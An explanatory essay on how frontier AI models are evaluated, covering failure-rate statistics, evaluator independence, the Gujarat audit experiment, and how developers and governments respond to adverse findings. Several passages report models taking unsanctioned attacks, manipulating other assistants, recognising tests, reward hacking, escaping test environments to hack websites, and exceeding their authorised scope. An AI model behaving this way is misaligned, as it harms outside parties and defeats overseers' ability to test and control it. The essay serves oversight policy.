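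OpenAI's simulation shows how easily a short test can miss a real problem. Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, a rate of about 0.063 per cent. At that rate, an evaluator who picked 300 such tasks at random would have an 83 per cent chance of seeing no serious flags, although a million tasks would produce about 630.

More runs would lower the bound, but an evaluator would need 3 million clean runs to get it down to one in a million. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, they would cost about $500 million.

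**Why the real bound is usually worse.** Test runs are rarely independent. Imagine a test like UK AISI's, with 100 exercises and five runs of each, in which nothing goes wrong. If all 500 runs were independent, the upper bound would be 0.6 per cent. But five attempts at the same exercise tend to turn out alike. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of runs,

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

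where *m* is the number of runs per exercise and *r* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 5 and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 runs are worth only about 167, and the bound rises to 1.8 per cent. If every repetition simply reproduced the first result, they would be worth 100 and the bound would be 3 per cent. Even that may be optimistic, because one AI model wrote all of UK AISI's exercises from the same guidance, so they probably resemble each other.

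A count of failures can also make a few bad runs look like many separate events, because failures can be connected. UK AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions in July by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only two of them by Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One attack by Mythos 5 involved a malicious code change, several fake accounts and an attempt to manipulate other people's AI assistants.

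The formula also assumes that the test resembles ordinary use. Evaluators often choose unusually difficult or tempting situations, as UK AISI did, because waiting for a rare failure in everyday tasks would take too long. The measured failure rate can therefore be far higher than the rate in ordinary use. It can also be too low, because millions of customers will create situations that no evaluator thought of.

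Deliberate attackers are a separate problem because they keep trying until something works, then reuse it and share it. By December 2025, UK AISI's specialists had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tested. The time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Safeguards are therefore better measured by the hours of skilled effort needed to defeat them than by the percentage of bad requests a model refuses.

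### Setting a pass mark

Few existing rules on AI testing state what counts as a failure. A usable pass mark would have to specify the hazard, the kind of tasks, the tolerable failure rate and the required confidence. It would also have to fix the test conditions, including the token limit and whether safeguards are on. For example, a regulator might require 95 per cent confidence that a model attacks outsiders in fewer than 1 per cent of runs on a secret set of hacking exercises. A model with no failures would need about 300 independent runs to pass, and one with a few failures would need more.

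On UK AISI's test, such a rule would clearly reject Mythos 5 and Astra. Given enough runs, it would pass Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which may have scored well partly because they recognised the test. It would probably also pass GPT-5.5, which mostly held back because the attack was difficult. Once a licence depended on the score, developers would have a strong reason to train for it, and might produce models that are better at recognising tests but no safer. A pass mark therefore needs to be accompanied by evidence about whether models recognise the test, and by new exercises that developers haven't seen.

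A threshold for dangerous abilities usually works differently, because a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards but may still be released. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity after the model broke out of a web browser's protections and found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI both set this threshold and decided that Astra had met it. To its credit, the company reached an inconvenient conclusion about its own product, but the public can't count on every developer to do the same.

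Evaluators are better placed to design the measurement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics instead of only checking those a company has chosen. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, whose standards would need final government approval. This division of labour seems sensible. Specialists can estimate that a model fails once in 10,000 tasks, but they can't determine from their expertise alone whether the public should accept that risk. That depends on how bad each failure would be and how often people will use the model. Elected governments have a better claim to make this decision than developers or the people they hire to test their models.

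### False reassurance

Tests could do more harm than good if people trust them too much. A minister may hear that a model has passed and assume it is safe, or a developer may use the result to justify cheaper safeguards. This worry has some scientific support. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that many important properties of AI systems might remain impossible to verify effectively, even if evaluators could be certain they had the right model and a secure place to test it. In September 2026, UK AISI acknowledged that finding kinds of failure not seen in earlier models was still an open problem.

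The usual reply is that limited evidence is better than none. This is most convincing for bad results, because one well-documented attack by a model proves that it can carry one out, however few runs there were. Without UK AISI's work, customers might have known only that Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's tests. Clean results are also useful if people adjust their confidence by the right amount. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious hazard, and a test would detect the hazard half of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 11 per cent (0.1/0.9). If the model tends to recognise the test, so that the detection rate is only 10 per cent, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent.

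Whether testing helps overall then depends on what people do after a clean result. In an invented example, 20 of 100 models have a serious hazard, and ordinary safeguards would prevent harm from 10 of them.

| | Models that cause harm if developers keep their safeguards | Models that cause harm if developers drop them after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| **No testing** | 10 | – |
| **Tests that detect half of the hazards** | 5 | 10 |
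| **Tests that detect a tenth of the hazards** | 9 | 18 |

The example assumes that developers fix every hazard that a test detects. Even weak tests reduce harm a little if everyone keeps their other precautions. If developers relax those precautions after passing a test, fairly good tests do not reduce harm and weak ones nearly double it.

The objection is therefore a poor argument against testing, though it does give a strong reason not to treat a pass as permission to remove safeguards. After the Astra tests, UK AISI advised that preventing harm may also require monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), but warned that both could become less reliable as models improve.

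## Who pays, appoints and edits the evaluators

An evaluator can detect a serious hazard and still report a mild one because someone it depends on would prefer that. Private evaluators depend on developers for fees, future contracts and access to models. Government evaluators depend on politicians, who set their budgets and may be able to dismiss the director or stop publication. An evaluator that wants to keep a client may run one fewer test or choose a gentler word in the summary, without anyone offering a bribe or telling an outright lie.

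### How a client gets the report it wants

Credit ratings offer some evidence that fees influence evaluators. Some rating agencies are paid by the companies they rate and others by investors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of one agency of each kind. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

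Auditors come under more pressure when they also do other work for the client. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing AI, gives the example of the energy company Enron, which paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Andersen feared losing a very lucrative client. The paper also criticises a "cooperative audit" of Pymetrics, a company that sold AI hiring tools, because the auditors let Pymetrics help frame the audit's questions.

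Even if an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on its findings, a favourable report may still win it the next contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to get below 15 per cent. There are hardly that many frontier developers, so it would have to find other customers or accept a higher limit.

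Even an evaluator that takes no fees depends on developers for access. METR says it accepts no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), but it could examine internal models at four of them only because they allowed it. A developer that disliked the result could decline to invite it back.

The company may also edit the report. OpenAI's current agreements, for example, let it make some redactions. An investor writing in the Financial Express distinguishes between protecting technical details and protecting a company from embarrassment. He suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and that the public version give the reasons for redactions and note any serious disagreement.

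Many of the people qualified to evaluate frontier models also have a personal financial interest, because they used to work for a developer and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they examine, but would let others on the team keep theirs if they disclose them. A stricter rule might leave too few qualified people, and former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares quickly.

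### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different incentives produce more honest reports comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors evidently weren't doing that work.

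Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The sample was all 473 plants there that had to submit audits. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
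- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

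Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Presumably a reading just below the limit attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one.

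Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant as compliant. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of particulate readings under the new rules were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat checks.

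In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the economists belong, reports that air and water pollution fell by 28 per cent. In the original results, water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall effect also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

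The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because of how the regulator set penalties. The regulator responded with a closure notice or a power cut to more than 70 per cent of readings above ten times the limit, but to less than 10 per cent of readings under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed the behaviour of the plants most likely to be severely punished.

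The experiment tested the four changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment also ran for only two years, and auditors and checkers might learn to collude over a longer period. Even so, Gujarat found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom.

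### A field with few evaluators and few clients

Paying evaluators from a common fund would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could still supply the money, as Gujarat's plants now do through a fixed fee, provided they couldn't withhold it from an evaluator they disliked.

Random assignment would be weaker for frontier AI because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, and they have different specialities. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas a lottery to choose who assesses a model's alignment might have two or three candidates. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for work of this sort, but *Outsider Oversight* notes that long tenure can reduce an auditor's independence.

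Repeat checks would have to be more frequent for AI evaluators than for Gujarat's auditors if each evaluator does fewer assessments a year. If each audit has a one-in-five chance of being checked, a team with 15 plants, the most that the Gujarat rules allow, has a 3.5 per cent chance (0.8¹⁵) of getting through the year without a check. An AI evaluator with five assessments a year would have a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). Reducing that to 3.5 per cent would mean repeating about half of its assessments.

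AI evaluations are also harder to check by repeating them than Gujarat's audits were. The auditors and checkers there took the same samples by the same standard method, but two honest AI evaluators can get very different results because one gave the model more tokens or better tools. A bonus for matching the second team might then reward evaluators for guessing what that team would do. Repeat checks work much better for fixed tests, such as a set of simulated hacking exercises, than for open-ended investigations.

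Having few evaluators could help in one respect, because each has a valuable reputation to lose. If a well-known evaluator were caught softening one report, every other report it had written would lose credibility. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but add that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliably honest without regulatory oversight.

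### Boeing's delegated inspectors

Aviation offers a warning about keeping evaluators on the company's payroll. The Federal Aviation Administration, on which Amodei models his proposed agency, has long let selected Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf, because it can't inspect everything itself and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. But Boeing pays those employees and decides their promotions.

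Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA delegates some of its certification work to employees of the manufacturers it regulates, and a House committee concluded in 2020 that this system of oversight created inherent conflicts of interest. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software involved in the crashes, so delegation wasn't the only failure. Congress kept delegation, but gave the FAA a say in which employees do this work and set penalties for managers who interfere with them.

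Like Boeing's delegates, the internal teams that the White House Accord asks AI companies to set up are paid by the company they evaluate, but no regulator approves them. An embedded evaluator is more independent because another organisation pays their salary, though someone who spends months in a developer's office may also hope for a job there.

### CAISSI and the White House

A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's money, which removes one conflict of interest. But in 2026 the US testing centre CAISI lost much of its independence from the White House.

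In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would submit models for testing. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the executive order on cyber capabilities. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The order had been a victory for Cairncross, who wanted security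 considerations to count for more in evaluations.

By November the centre had still not resumed publication, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was acting director. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

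Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but outsiders would have trouble finding out without published reports. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

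Other people see an advantage in the new arrangement, because the president's attention might bring the centre more prominence and money. This is plausible, since even an independent evaluator has no effect if nobody consults it. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable shortly before the government restricted them, but Transformer found that the centre's work had little influence on the decision.

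UK AISI is also close to its government, and AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. Yet it continues to publish, and Transformer notes that developers' own reports on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 credit it with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISSI with none. An evaluator therefore seems able to have access to senior officials and still do useful public work, as long as those officials let it decide what to publish. Some findings need to stay secret, but that is a better reason to remove dangerous details from reports than to stop publishing reports.

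OpenAI and other companies urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power. OpenAI may value the centre's expertise, or may expect civilian scientists to be more lenient than security agencies, which could delay its products.

### A standards board outside government

The Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that any new federal regulator would share CAISI's weakness. He writes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune wants an office that can block releases, and the Treasury wants a FINRA-style body that reports to a Treasury official. In each case, the president could dismiss the person in charge. An official might then block or approve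 a model depending on whether its developer had annoyed the president.

Gadinis would start from the companies' own procedures. Every major developer already publishes a safety framework, and Microsoft's internal reviewers have handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019. He thinks developers still need a mandatory written standard and independent auditors to check that they meet it. He doubts that internal checks are enough on their own, citing the failure of OpenAI's nonprofit board to restrain its chief executive.

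His model is international accounting. Professional bodies set up a standards committee in London in 1973, and for about 25 years it was a club. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

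This history supports independence from industry more clearly than independence from government, since the club reformed only when a powerful regulator demanded it. An AI standards board would need a similar push, and by Gadinis's own account the SEC now answers to the White House too. Good standards also don't settle who pays the auditors. Enron's accounts had to follow standards written by an independent American board, but its auditor still depended on Enron for fees.

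Critics object that a body funded by the companies it oversees can't discipline them. A *Financial Express* article compares this to a pharmaceutical company paying for a drug trial, picking the investigators, deciding which results to publish, and then assuring patients that the trial was independent. If three developers supply most of a body's budget, its staff know that a damaging report might lead to a loss of funding.

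In the comparison, though, the company pays the evaluator, appoints it and edits its reports. These roles can be separated, as in Gujarat's present scheme, where plants pay a fixed fee but can't choose the auditor. Industry funding is therefore tolerable if it is a levy that companies can't cut or withdraw, and if they have no say in appointments or reports. A voluntary body would find this hard to guarantee, because any member could leave and stop paying.

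### Evaluators' ties to effective altruism

According to Curi, critics also object that people at METR and other private evaluators have close ties to the developers they would police and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of the movement's members consider advanced AI a grave danger.

An evaluator who already believes AI may cause a catastrophe might exaggerate a worrying result, while one whose friends work for a developer might play it down, and these biases won't cancel out.

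Some personal links between evaluators and AI companies are very close. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined the board after the investigation ended. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, and in July Transformer described him as CAISSI's head of AI safety. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluate models.

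That reply is fair about competence, but it doesn't address the appearance of a conflict of interest, which could give a company or government an excuse to reject an unwelcome report. Public registers of financial and personal ties would help readers judge for themselves.

The alternatives have drawbacks too. The contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI for clients, so it would face pressure to please them. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have a strong reason to look for faults, but they could also learn a rival's secrets. A better answer to suspicions of ideological bias is to publish methods in enough detail for a sceptical evaluator to repeat the test.

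### The safeguards and who has them

The table compares the main safeguards with the proposals.

| Safeguard | Evidence for it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody other than the developer chooses the evaluator** | The Gujarat experiment, as part of a package | Hassabis's standards body, if review becomes compulsory |
| **Pay comes from a common fund** | The same | Hassabis's body, though mostly with industry money |
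| **A second team repeats some of the work** | The same | Not a stated requirement of any leading plan |
| **Auditors sell no other services to the client** | Research on financial auditing | Brundage and colleagues' proposals |
| **Evaluators control their published conclusions** | Mostly experience, including CAISSI's | The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions |
| **Politicians can't dismiss the people in charge at will** | Mostly experience, including CAISSI's | Gadinis's standards board |

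Hassabis's body does best on the safeguards with the strongest evidence, because it would test models itself and could later make its tests compulsory. The Standards Authority that grew out of his plan looks weaker, because certifying auditors doesn't stop a developer from hiring the most lenient certified one. Amodei's agency could have the same problem if it licensed testers and let developers choose among them.

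A government could appoint the private auditors instead. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that this would reduce conflicts of interest, unless the auditor also sells other services to the developer. It also warns that the added bureaucracy could cause delays and that private auditors may need security clearances to see sensitive evidence. Choosing auditors at random from an approved list would make it harder for an official to pick a friendly one.

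Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit. Under the White House Accord, each company still chooses its own auditor.

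## What happens after an adverse finding

An honest report on a dangerous model improves safety only if someone then changes the model, its safeguards or the rules for its use. Outside the EU, developers mostly have no legal duty to respond to an evaluator's findings. The best evidence on how often they respond comes from a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler for the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard.

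### Counting the responses

The researchers gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Many didn't call for a response from any particular company, so the researchers narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
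| **Distinct findings about frontier models** | 1,120 |
| **Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer** | 211 |
| **Findings that also met criteria for significant risk** | 179 |
| **Findings with a specific, proportionate and credited company response** | 25 |

A finding counted as adverse only if it was empirical and pointed to a hazard that might be credible under frontier developers' own public safety frameworks. The researchers also set the criteria for significant risk in advance. Companies therefore can't easily dismiss the result by saying that outsiders invented the standard or changed it after seeing the answers.

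The study counts a response only if the company took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and both documented the step in public and credited the evaluation. Suppose an evaluator shows that a model will explain how to make a virus more infectious if the user claims to be a vaccine researcher. If the developer added a filter for such requests and thanked the evaluator in its system card, the document that developers publish with a new model, that would count as a response. Adding the same filter without mentioning the evaluator would not count, nor would only issuing a statement about how seriously the developer takes biological risks.

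By this standard, 154 of the 179 significant findings (86 per cent) had no response. Governments didn't do much better. The study documents some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 per cent), but only one case involved binding action.

The study concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. This is a narrower claim than "companies ignore 86 per cent of warnings".

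### Fixes that leave no trace

A developer that fixes a fault privately looks the same in this count as one that does nothing. Private fixes are probably common when evaluators see a model early. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing and fixing before a developer decides on release. If the cycle works, the public never gets the faulty version, and the developer and evaluator have little to announce.

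Some fixes do become public. OpenAI says that when CAISI found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also says it made changes after UK AISI reported weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. In both cases, a government institute worked with the company and told it about the problem privately. An academic who tests a public product and then publishes a paper has no comparable channel, and the company may never mention the paper even if its engineers read it.

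Companies also differ in how visible they make outside work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind pays outside testers for their time and receives their raw data. Its own experts then rate the severity of the results and write the reports, which could easily present a fix prompted by an outsider's discovery as the company's own work. xAI told the institute it had commissioned outside tests but didn't name the testers, so nobody could trace a fix back to them. It also said it had released the same version of the model that went through the final round of tests. That round therefore led to no retraining, perhaps because earlier rounds had already dealt with the serious problems.

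System cards are a poor record of what happens after an adverse finding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classifies 68 per cent as internal. That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per card. Brundage and colleagues add that the cards often omit details of method. A card might include an evaluator's name but not its findings or the company's response.

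The true response rate is probably well above the 14 per cent the Belfer Center found, since companies may have dealt with some findings privately. If they had done so for half of the 154 unanswered findings, the rate would be 57 per cent. But to reach 80 per cent, they would have had to deal privately with 119 of the 154, or more than three quarters.

Timing may also have lowered the count, because a finding from late August 2026 had less than three months to get a response before the study came out. A company may also retire a model instead of fixing it, which removes the hazard only if the next model doesn't have the same fault.

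The opposite error can also occur, when a company gets credit for a fix that doesn't work. METR and Redwood Research, for example, hadn't checked OpenAI's patches for the flaws they found. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them, so an evaluator may never learn whether a fix still works after the next update.

Repeating the tests would be a better way to find unannounced fixes than reading company statements. In UK AISI's test, supply-chain attacks nearly disappeared between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. An effective response would look like this, whether or not the system card credited UK AISI, but the same result could also occur if the newer model were better at recognizing the test.

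Regular public tests could supply the data for such comparisons. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives its latest rates as 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these public assessments itself. If Google's next Flash model scores 5 per cent on a comparable but unfamiliar test, something has probably changed, whatever the company says, while a score of 60 per cent would leave little reason to rely on a statement about Google's commitment to safety.

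### What other fields require

The Belfer Center's study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

Transport is the most useful comparison, because its best-known American investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), can't order anyone to fix anything. It investigates accidents and sends recommendations to whoever could prevent the next one, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. By its own count, recipients have still carried out more than 80 per cent of its recommendations acceptably.

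The procedure helps explain this. When the board sends a recommendation to the US Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the aviation and railway regulators, federal law gives the secretary 90 days to reply in writing. The reply must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for anything it adopts and reasons, which the public can read, for anything it rejects. The board tracks the recommendation until it closes the file and records whether the action was acceptable. Airlines and manufacturers don't have this legal duty, but the board asks them to reply as well and publishes how they responded.

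The 80 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the Belfer Center's 14 per cent, so the two don't show that AI companies are six times worse than railways. The NTSB reads letters from the recipients of its recommendations, so it knows about actions they never made public. Its recommendations also name a recipient and a step to take, while an AI evaluation might only report that a model failed 12 per cent of the time. An evaluator that wants a response could easily do the same by ending each report with a request that the company can accept or refuse.

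A high acceptance rate can also hide long delays over the most expensive recommendations. In 1970, after two commuter trains collided in Connecticut, the NTSB called for systems that would stop a train automatically if its driver made a mistake. Railways resisted the cost, and the railway regulator judged for many years that the benefits didn't justify it. The duty to reply to recommendations kept the proposal under discussion, but it took a law to get the equipment installed. Congress required it on the main passenger routes and some freight lines in October 2008, a month after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. The railways finished installing it at the end of 2020, 50 years after the first recommendation.

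Financial oversight makes better use of publicity. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, set up a board to inspect audit firms. If the board criticises a firm's quality controls, it keeps that part of its report confidential for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm hasn't dealt with the criticism by then. An AI evaluation body could do the same with a much shorter deadline. This would give a company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, and a reason to fix it promptly.

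Developers' current promises are much looser. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to outside evaluation only "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". These phrases concern whether an evaluation happens, so a company could keep its promise without responding to the results. Illinois will require an annual independent audit, but it checks compliance with that part of the state's law. A developer might not have to respond to a dangerous ability that breaks none of those requirements.

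A duty to reply needn't be a heavy burden. The Belfer Center's 179 significant findings cover 42 months, or about four a month for the whole industry. Even if better access multiplied that number by five, companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could afford to reply.

The NTSB's 90-day deadline for replies would be too long. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about three months, so a reply might concern a model that few people still used. A two-week deadline for a first reply would suit the field better, with an immediate reply required for anything attackers could exploit. The company should also have to let the evaluator repeat the test after the fix. Otherwise the rule would mostly lead companies to write good replies rather than fix the problems.

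### The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shows that a government can get a quick response without any of this procedure.

The directive was a poor match for the hazard, a reported way around the models' safeguards. It covered only foreign nationals, though an American who knew the workaround could presumably have used it just as easily. In practice, it also shut out all the customers who had never heard of the workaround. Officials may have had intelligence about particular foreign users that would make the order look more sensible. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could review it.

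Outside evaluation doesn't seem to have mattered much, since CAISSI's work had little influence on the decision. The report of a bypass was a kind of adverse finding, and probably the decisive one. It should also have been easy to check. Specialists may need many hours to discover a new bypass, but a competent evaluator can usually try a documented one in an afternoon.

An evaluation body could therefore have improved the decision without much delay. The government could have suspended access at once, asked the body to reproduce the bypass within a day or two, and given Anthropic the result. The company could then have fixed the weakness and asked for a second test, so the length of the suspension would have depended on the state of the safeguards. As things stood, Anthropic could perhaps have gone to court, but an ordinary lawsuit takes far longer than 18 days. The EU's power to restrict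 models in its own market is at least based on a statute that defines who may use it and on what grounds.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI itself shelved a model, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report of 28 September relayed by Reuters. The company had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but in internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. ITPro gave the same reason.

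This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can lead it to withhold a product, but weaker evidence that they would do so in a quieter year. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another accident caused by a model known to exceed its authority could have been ruinous for OpenAI, and regulators and reporters were watching the company. A developer with the same test results but less public attention might have released the model with a warning.

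No public account credits an outside evaluator with the decision, but UK AISI published results on a similar fault, GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks, in the same month. Those results might have influenced what OpenAI's staff looked for or how seriously they took what they found. They might equally have had no effect, because OpenAI had evidence of the problem from its own accidents. Under the Belfer Center's method, the shelving would count as a response to UK AISI only if OpenAI said so.

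Nobody outside the company could review the decision either. This matters even when a developer chooses caution, because the same people could have decided to release the model, and outsiders would have had no more say. Shelving a public release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. But a model can do its task honestly and still break into someone else's computer along the way, so that score doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the fault that had stopped GPT-6.1. To find out, an evaluator would need the earlier model's test results and permission to run the same tests on the later one.

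### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and the way the company tests its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws much older than frontier AI. It alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering anyone with a computer on the internet, and that it misled customers and the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring while missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped.

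California wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The changes would include better monitoring and more secure test environments, and the state also seeks $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

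That penalty could be trivial or enormous, depending on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000. If it counted every customer who had seen a misleading promise, the penalty could reach billions of dollars. The order to change the company's practices would matter more for safety than either sum, because it would legally require OpenAI to fix problems, which evaluators' reports do not.

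The accident prompted the lawsuit, though outside investigators seem to have contributed to the case. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, says the complaint describes about 1,200 agents on a message board, about 700 of which went further. METR had published the same two numbers in August after the outside investigation of the break-in. It looks as though the state used that work, but it could also have got the figures from OpenAI.

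The state has also had trouble getting access. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The complaint says OpenAI replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. If the accusation is accurate, an official with legal power to demand documents learned less about some incidents than a private evaluator might have learned by invitation. A court can order OpenAI to produce the rest, but the process would probably be slow.

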